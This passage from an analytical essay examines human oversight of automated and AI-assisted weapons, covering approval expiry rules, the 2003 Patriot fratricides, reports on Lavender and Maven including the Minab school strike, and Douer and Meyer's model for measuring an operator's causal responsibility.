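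Devitt's commander has to know a lot about how the machine works, including how it reasons and how reliable its sensors are. The naval officer in Brutzman and colleagues' proposal mainly has to understand the sequence of goals, constraints and outcomes. The officer can then rely on the robot within each phase, provided it has qualified for that kind of mission, much as a captain relies on a qualified sailor to steer. Brutzman and colleagues suggest four levels of qualification, from saving lives close to the ship to using lethal force against a deceptive enemy.

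The naval approach is more practical for an officer who approves several missions a day, but its clear diagrams can hide unreliable steps. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95% confidence that the object ahead is an enemy truck. The figure may be trustworthy in ordinary light, but in fog the software may classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy may have put out cardboard shapes to fool it. If the diagram shows only an arrow from "target identified" to "request permission to fire", it gives the officer no reason to check whether the identification is reliable in those conditions.

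The two proposals would work well together. Mission orders could define precisely what the robot may do, and a directive could record the conditions in which the planners expect its sensors to work.

By 2020, the naval researchers had run the sailor mission as an interactive simulation of a team of people and robots. Slides from the Naval Postgraduate School list field experiments as a further step. These simulations mainly test the orders. To test the officers, researchers could pause the simulation at each exception and ask them to predict what the robot will do next, then compare officers who had rehearsed the mission with officers who had only read the orders. The project's website, the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, describes its vision as commanders who are "confident in authorizing life-saving or lethal force". Measuring confidence is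 a poor substitute for testing predictions, since watching a polished simulation could make officers more confident without making their predictions more accurate.

### Approval that expires

Suppose a storm damages a bridge on the fourth day of the harbour mission, and the authorities open a ferry route through the area. The directive's assumption that there would be no ferries is now false, but nobody has withdrawn the commander's approval.

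Devitt's proposal deals with part of this problem. The vehicle would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and adapt to changes such as an unexpected loss of fuel. When communications resumed, it would send its records to the commander, and planners could use them to improve the next directive. But the nine kinds of content in her proposal do not include an expiry date or a rule that the approval lapses when an assumption fails.

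The naval orders come closer, because breaking a constraint can end a phase. Brutzman and colleagues mention permission periods and "time-outs for delegation", which presumably end the robot's authority after a set time. They also list conditions that should stop a robot from repeating a task, such as low power, damage or a possible danger to friendly forces, but leave writing all of these as precise constraints to future work. If the harbour vehicle's planners had made "no ferries in the area" a constraint, a ferry's arrival would have triggered an exception.

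An explicit expiry rule could build on both proposals. If T is a deadline and A₁ to Aₖ are the assumptions on which the commander relied, the rule is:

approval is valid = (the time is before T) and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₖ

If the vehicle cannot tell whether an assumption it is supposed to check still holds, it should treat the assumption as false. Only its authority to use force should then lapse, because it still has to navigate and get home, and a robot tracking a drowning sailor should keep doing so. Devitt points out that commanders are also responsible for what their machines fail to do, and asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if helping would reveal its position.

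Planners also have to choose how many assumptions to include. Suppose the harbour directive has 20, each with an independent 1% chance of failing each day. The chance that all of them hold for ten days is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so most approvals would lapse before the mission ended. For a one-day mission, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Commanders whose approvals keep lapsing will be tempted to delete assumptions, but shortening missions would be safer.

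The vehicle cannot detect some changes, such as a ceasefire. If governments agree to one at the end of the second day and the vehicle is out of contact, a ten-day approval leaves it free to attack for another eight days. An approval that lapses after 24 hours unless renewed would limit this to a day. However, renewal requires communication, which could reveal the vehicle's position to an enemy, and operators could easily start approving daily renewals by reflex. Like the warning at the second trigger pull, the renewal screen should focus on what has changed, but it should also list the assumptions that only a person can check.

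## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its crews had no acknowledgement screen like Georgia Tech's. They learned their rules of engagement from orders and training, and the system's software determined which objects in the sky those rules applied to.

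### How a battery decides to fire

A battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. An officer and an assistant operate the system from a van, where a third soldier handles communications. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

Patriot has two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He considers the automatic mode mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement.

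Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have operated only in a nuclear war, when almost any risk of a mistaken shot would have been acceptable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to tell apart. The Army initially told units not to use the automatic mode. Units began to use it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Hawley thinks the Army's pride in Patriot's performance in that war then made it complacent.

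In 2003, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The rule of engagement for self-defence left open what counted as an anti-radiation missile, and the computer's classification criteria filled that in. They covered an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Simplified, the two rules fit together like this:

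classified as an anti-radiation missile = (flight profile matches) and (no friendly reply)

may fire in self-defence = (classified as an anti-radiation missile) and (heading for the battery)

Substituting the first line into the second gives a rule that a battery may fire at anything that approaches it like a missile and does not identify itself. An officer might well have hesitated to sign that as an order, because it would allow the battery to fire at a friendly aircraft with a broken radio. The rule was much harder to notice when it was split between a short order and a computer's settings.

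### The loss of the Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the first shootdown. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had checked its IFF equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times. But the equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the crew may have had no cockpit warning of it. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any IFF query during the mission.

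As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight profile matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on a battery's radar display showed such a missile coming straight at the crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. (Hawley's 2007 review of Patriot gives less than ten seconds, perhaps because he counts a shorter part of the sequence.) The crew launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

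| Question | What settled it | Answer that night |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fly like an anti-radiation missile? | Criteria in the computer | Yes, once the descent began |
| Does it identify itself as friendly? | The battery's IFF query | No reply |
| May the battery fire at such a missile? | Rules of engagement, which the crew applied | Yes, in self-defence |
| Should it fire now? | The crew's judgement and training | Yes |

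The crew's check was weak because the computer already used an unanswered query as one reason to classify something as a missile. One dead transponder could therefore produce both the missile symbol and its apparent confirmation. "Primed" double checks in hospitals are similar, in that the second nurse starts from the first one's answer.

All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 as well as the encrypted Mode 4, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, so it could not query the Tornado in that mode. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely, although if the Tornado's IFF had lost power, it might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

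The board identified contributory factors on both sides. The classification criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. It judged that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft from being misclassified. It also criticised the Patriot crews' firing doctrine and training, the planning of aircraft routes without taking the batteries' positions into account, and misleading instructions for aircrew on flying without IFF.

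Another factor was that the battery was operating "autonomously", by which the board meant that it was cut off from other units. The term did not refer to the automatic mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

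The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that a person authorised it, but Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. Even if the crew pressed the button, their part may have been small, because they could add very little to the information the computer gave them.

### The order that fired a missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They had the batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Patriot could then select a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

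On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre. In Hawley's account, the tactical director there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was ready, and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

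NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the US Central Command's investigation, which describes the staff as needing to launch a missile quickly. This account makes the shot sound more deliberate than Hawley's does. The accounts also differ on the original error. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the batteries and the command centre mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile, and that the Patriot missile's seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby.

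If Hawley is right about the order, the commanders' safeguard failed because the person operating it did not know what the machine would do next. Even a perfect read-back of "launchers to ready" would not have helped. The director needed to be asked something like "What will happen when the first launcher becomes ready?"

### Training crews to trust the machine

In 2004 an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory to explain how the Army had got into this position. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Their training consisted largely of fixed routines, and their evaluations measured how well they performed those routines. Soldiers who were good at the drills therefore believed they were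 ready for combat, and so did their commanders. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets. These warnings were not added to training or operating procedures, and crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. According to Hawley, developers had assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but never tested whether they could. The Army, however, was teaching crews that the system would not make such errors. It had also cut training and reduced the experience of its crews after the 1991 war.

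According to the Defense Science Board, whose task force studied Patriot's performance in Iraq, trusting the system was especially dangerous there because most of the aircraft and missiles in the sky were friendly. A largely automatic system makes sense against a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in Iraq, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

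The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in those 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. American batteries made only 11 engagements in the war, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. Only one of the 11 was against a target that Patriot had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and that target was the Tornado. A crew could have been told, correctly, that Patriot classified almost every aircraft accurately and still have had good reason to doubt its alarms.

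Patriot did well against the real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A crew that hesitated over every alarm could have let one of those missiles through.

### Following the procedure and understanding it

The crew that shot down the Tornado followed the procedure. The symbol showed an anti-radiation missile, the query got no reply, and the rules allowed the crew to fire. Someone who understood how the computer had classified the object would have known that a missing reply could also mean broken equipment on a friendly aircraft. If they had known that the classification criteria were based on missiles from around the world, they might have asked whether Iraq was likely to have fired one from that direction. They would also have known that the classification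 might change with the object's path. The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

Knowing that the computer misclassifies some targets does not make it safe to wait, however, because the crew may still not know which classifications are wrong. From inside the van, a missile appeared to be coming at the crew, and a real one could have killed them. They needed to know what could mislead the computer and to have a quick way to check whether it had been misled, such as a direct link to headquarters. They had neither, since their training had covered generic threats but not the threats specific to Iraq or how to spot a false alarm.

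A step like the Georgia Tech responsibility advisor might not have saved the Tornado. Its screen would probably have displayed something like "Fire on anti-radiation missiles that attack the battery", and any sensible crew would have accepted that. The danger was in how the computer defined an anti-radiation missile, which a plain-text summary of the order would have left out. A more useful screen would have shown that the computer might classify a descending aircraft with a failed IFF as a missile, and that friendly aircraft were descending towards a nearby base.

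No crew saw either screen, so the shootdowns do not test whether acknowledging rules one by one works. They do not isolate the effect of training either. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot, even with the same crew and drills. The Defense Science Board found that the Mode 4 system performed very poorly in general, as it had in many prewar exercises.

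### Who answered for the deaths

Nobody faced punishment for shooting down the Tornado. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

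Clearing the crew seems fair, since they had done what the Army trained them to do with the information they had. But the same finding implicates the people who wrote the procedures, and the published conclusions name none of them. Many people contributed, including whoever chose the broad criteria, drafted the rules of engagement, or sent the battery to war before its communications equipment arrived. This differs from the responsibility gap that worries Matthias, because the machine's makers could have predicted everything it did, and tests had already revealed the weakness.

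After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, holding that he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The director had given the order, and his job required him to know which mode the batteries were in. But with the safeguard the Army had given him, an order to prepare was in effect an order to fire.

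Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a similar case about military software in general. The Pentagon usually sets a system's requirements at the start and lets operators try the system near the end, when changes are expensive. In the paper, Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

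An earlier Patriot failure shows how little developers could know about the way crews used their product. In 1991, a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

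### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that approval often takes too long when a ballistic missile is on its way. No more missiles came, so the arrangement went untested in the war. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

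The British worked on making IFF failures on aircraft easier to detect. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of IFF failure.

The Army also changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley says perhaps the most important change was the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. But the Army did not make training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

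Early results were discouraging. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, along with a larger command post meant to give decision-makers a better picture than two people in a van could have. The soldiers had completed their training events beforehand but had not met the performance objectives. Hawley judged that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent during the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that such incidents still occurred in tests of later upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script.

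Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for an Army-sponsored study. They asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by potential harm to a mission, with eight points for the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9 points. Soldiers reported learning much of what they knew about the system on their own, often on deployment, and the researchers found that operator training still focused mainly on procedures.

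Automation bias received an average score of only 3.0. Most soldiers believed the Army's warnings about its consequences had ensured that crews would not simply go along with the machine. This could mean that the new training had worked, or that crews had become confident in their own scepticism. Highly experienced soldiers, however, thought operators might still rely on the system too much in other ways. These are opinions from a small group, and the study did not test whether anyone could recognise a wrong classification.

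Most of the soldiers also saw little difficulty in identifying aircraft and missiles if crews followed the established procedures. They had some grounds for this, because identification no longer depended on one soldier, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had also followed established procedures.

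## Approving targets proposed by AI

Patriot can fire by itself in its automatic mode, whereas Israel's Lavender and the American Maven Smart System are decision aids. They propose targets, and people decide whether to attack them. But the officer who approves a target may know only what the software displays about it.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of software that the Israeli army was using in Gaza. Lavender marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as possible bombing targets. The article alleges that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when the software marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

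According to the article, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check thoroughly why the software had selected someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). The source usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. Another source, whom the article calls B., said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds" (reported by Common Dreams). Checking only the target's sex would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but would miss a male civilian, such as a schoolteacher.

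The allegations come from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets, according to the text republished by Progressive Hub. +972 Magazine, which identifies them only by initials, shared their accounts with the Guardian, Fortune (2024) reported. The accounts are fairly good evidence that hasty reviews took place, but weaker evidence of how common they were, because the 20-second figure is one anonymous person's estimate of their own habit and nobody has published the army's records.

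The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers used AI, but disputed the account of human involvement. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position is that the computer's data is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions. This does not quite contradict the officers, because somebody who looks at a name for 20 seconds and authorises a bombing has made the decision, at least formally. The dispute is about what that person examined first, which the military's general assurance doesn't settle.

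+972 also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, according to the column. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. These figures only give a sense of scale, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

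Abraham's article opens with a 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom +972 identified as the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200. The book describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. A military that sees approval as a bottleneck has a reason to speed it up, and the easiest way is to ask the approver to check less.

### What is known about Maven in Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone and satellite footage than they could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew the following year after protests by its employees, and the data company Palantir took over. The resulting Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources on one map.

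The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 9 April they had hit more than 13,000, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, made the most direct official statement on approval in a March video: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). He also said that AI tools could reduce work that used to take hours or even days to seconds. Cooper did not name the tools, but senior American officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Pentagon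 and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed (Al-Monitor, April 2026).

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations that give some idea of what an approver sees. In them, the software draws a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite or drone feed. The user selects the target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. They can then order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the system. Analysts can also correct the labels the software gives to objects.

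Neither the demonstrations nor any other public source establishes what officers saw during the war. An approver might have had to confirm that the site was military, that the images were recent and that no civilians were nearby, or might only have had to press a button. It is also unclear whether anyone tested approvers on what the software could get wrong.

Approval also involves more than one screen. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays an account of American targeting by Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

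1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, and a list of places such as schools that forces must not strike.
3. A specialist matches targets with weapons.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff write orders for the units that will carry out the strikes.

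Pentagon policy requires people to select all the targets, and Maven speeds up at least some of these stages.

The pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed them. It averages one target every 86 seconds, which sounds close to the hurried reviews in Gaza, but many people can work at once. With 50 reviewers on duty around the clock and the targets shared evenly, each reviewer would have 72 minutes per target. They could also have started weeks before the war.

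The number of reviewers matters, and Maven is meant to reduce it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven performed as well as a well-regarded targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. That may be true, but CSIS gives no error rates for the two cells, and the smaller team has far fewer people who might notice something odd.

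### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts go as high as 175. Most of the dead were children.

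The school building had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall had separated it from the compound since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school had its own website. Military Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target and were still waiting for an official explanation in late March.

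The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by 23 October 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies on a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* gives a similar account, based on what officials told Bloomberg about the inquiry.

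Reporters disagree about the role of AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts could be right, because software can recommend a target from a list that people compiled. Reporters also disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Palantir built into Maven. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance, while Defense One describes it as an interface that helps other parts of Maven work together and does not directly recommend targets.

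| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Central Command used AI tools to speed up its work in Iran | Confirmed by Cooper |
| Maven helped pick priority targets and weapons | Attributed to senior officials by Klare |
| People make every final decision | Stated by Cooper as a general rule, without evidence about individual strikes |
| A person made the final decision at Minab | Believed by David Petraeus, a retired general, but not officially established |
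| Maven recommended the school site | Alleged in press accounts of the unpublished inquiry |
| Claude ranked the targets | Disputed |
| What approvers saw, what they had to confirm and how long they took | Unknown |
| Anyone checked the intelligence on the school shortly before the strike | Unknown |

The last row matters because two further checks existed. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and could ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether vetting took place.

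Even a slow and careful approval might have failed. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that the imagery was seven years old. An officer who checked the proposal against the database would have found that they matched, because both probably relied on the same outdated record. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem, because their check depended on the same missing radio reply as the computer's warning.

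A better approval screen would show the date of the latest image, when someone last checked the building's use, and any dissenting notes, such as the one from 2019. An officer who read "last image: seven years ago" would have had a reason to ask for a new one. But the screen can't display notes from systems it isn't connected to, so the databases would have to be linked first.

It is also unclear who will answer for the deaths. Albergotti's sources blame human error, but they mean error by the thousands of people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. The officer who approved the strike could blame the database, and the people who maintained it could say the officer had a duty to check. People could have prevented the mistake, but as with the Tornado, perhaps nobody will be held responsible.

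### Measuring the operator's share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure causal responsibility, meaning how much an operator contributes to a system's actions. This differs from role responsibility, which covers the duties assigned to the operator, and from legal and moral responsibility. For example, an officer might have a duty to approve or reject each proposed strike and still have almost no influence on which strikes happen.

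The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If something happens with probability p and otherwise does not happen, its entropy is:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has 0. An event with a 95% chance has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, because its outcome is fairly easy to guess.

Let Z be the final action, either a strike or no strike, and let Y₁ to Yₘ be the machine's measurements, Yₐ its analysis of them and Yₛ the action it selects. Douer and Meyer define the operator's share as:

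Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The bottom of the fraction is the total uncertainty in the action. The top is the uncertainty that remains once all of the machine's information is known, which the model attributes to the operator. If the machine's information completely determines what happens, the share is 0. If the action has nothing to do with the machine, the share is 1. For a simple weapon that classifies each object as a target or not, Douer and Meyer reduce the machine's information to that classification, Y:

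Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Suppose that a machine examines a large number of candidates and proposes half of them, and that nobody strikes anything else. If an officer approves a fraction a of the proposals, the army strikes a/2 of all candidates. Once the machine's classification is known, there is no uncertainty about the half that it did not propose, so only the officer's choices about the other half remain:

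share = ½ h(a) / h(a/2)

| Proposals approved | Uncertainty left once the proposal is known | Total uncertainty | Officer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

An officer who approves everything has a share of 0, which seems right, since the army would have struck the same targets without that officer. But a high share is not necessarily a good sign. A careful officer who rejects 5% of proposals because the targets are schools or clinics has a share of 0.14, and so does a bored officer who rejects 5% at random. The formula depends only on how often the officer departs from the proposals, not why. An officer who tossed a coin for each proposal would have a share of 0.62.

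The full definition does handle one kind of empty veto. Suppose the machine displays a confidence level for each proposal, and an officer rejects the 5% with the lowest confidence. The short formula gives this officer a share of 0.14, but the full definition gives 0, because anyone who knew the confidence levels could predict every rejection. Random vetoes still raise the score, because nothing in the machine predicts them.

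Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, but they do not claim that causal responsibility proves understanding. If officers' share of causal responsibility is nearly 0 over thousands of varied proposals, that is a reason to investigate, because either almost none of the proposals were objectionable or the officers failed to notice the ones that were. But if commanders rewarded officers for a higher share, officers could most easily raise it by rejecting a few proposals at random.

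### Why better machines leave people with less to do

Douer and Meyer also used the model to work out what an ideally rational operator would do. They assumed that the operator and the machine observe different features of an object, such as its appearance and its electronic signals, and that the operator knows how good the machine is. They then varied how well each could tell targets from everything else.

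In Douer and Meyer's main example, the operator's share fell below 0.2 once the machine was more than twice as good at this as the operator, and almost to 0 when it was more than three times as good. A rational operator would mostly follow such a machine. Requiring a person to approve each strike would then change few outcomes, but there would be a person to blame for them. They warn that operators may become "moral crumple zones", people who carry the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails.

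The operator's share also depends on how much their values differ from those of the machine's designers. An officer may consider a civilian death much worse than the designers did, and so demand stronger evidence before striking. In an example with a machine three times as good as the operator, the operator's share was below 10% when the two had similar thresholds for action, and between 40% and 50% when their thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. People are thus most useful as a check on an excellent machine when their values differ from its designers'.

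In the model, the share can also be the same whether the operator must approve an attack or only has the chance to stop it, because the model leaves out time. If an operator has ten seconds to decide and runs out of time, an attack that needs approval lapses, while one that goes ahead unless stopped proceeds. That difference could decide whether people live, so the result is a poor reason to treat the two arrangements as equivalent.

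The model also assumes that the operator and the machine behave the same way over time, which is not true when the operator becomes habituated. If an officer rejected 10% of proposals in the first week and none in the third, an average over the period would hide the change. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share when behaviour changes, which would at least show the decline.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

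*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items, which tended to appear on the screen as longer rectangles. A light also showed whether a classification system had labeled the item defective (red) or intact (green).

Sixty students took part in the first experiment. The rectangles were hard to tell apart for half of them and easier for the rest. Each student worked with two systems, which classified 69% and 87% of items correctly. They made 100 decisions with each, and the researchers treated the first 50 as practice. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

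A second experiment gave 30 students the harder rectangles and two systems. One was the accurate system from before. The other was equally good at telling defective items from intact ones but had a much lower threshold for raising an alarm, so it caught 99.6% of defective items but also showed a red light for 65% of intact ones.

The researchers compared the share the model predicted for an ideal user with the share they calculated from the students' decisions. They also asked the students to rate how much they had contributed on a scale from 1 to 7.

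| Students' task | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard, second experiment | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard, second experiment | Many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six averages, measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 with predicted shares and 0.94 with felt contribution. This supports the model's account of what raises and lowers the operator's share. But figures can rise and fall together without being close in size, and in two of the six cases the students' measured share was more than three times the prediction.

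In those two cases, the students had a hard task and a good system to assist them. They overestimated their own ability and took on extra responsibility by overruling the system too often, which made the results worse. In the first experiment, the students and the system together performed worse than the system alone, so the students would have done better by always following the light.

Military officers might rely on the machine too much, unlike the students, who relied on it too little. The officers whom +972 interviewed described doing so. The students saw after every decision whether they had been right, and nobody was waiting for them to finish. An officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the building, and may have a commander who wants more targets. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the model than for how people will behave in a targeting cell.

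The questionnaire results may transfer better to officers. The students' sense of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. If the same is true of officers, telling them that a system is excellent could make them feel less responsible for the targets it proposes, even if they have as much power to refuse as before.

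### Judging a single approval

The share is an average over many decisions, so it cannot determine whether one officer was at fault for one strike. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added measures for that purpose. One estimates how far the person's own observations, as opposed to the machine's, shaped their view of the situation. Another scores how reasonable their choice was, given what they knew at the time:

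reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action) / e^(expected value of the best action)

The best available choice scores 1, and much worse choices score close to 0. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 95% chance that a building is a barracks and a 5% chance that it is a school. Someone has assigned a value of 1 to striking a barracks, −100 to striking a school and 0 to not striking. The expected value of approval is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, and the value of refusal is 0. Refusal therefore scores 1, and approval scores e^−4.05, or about 0.02.

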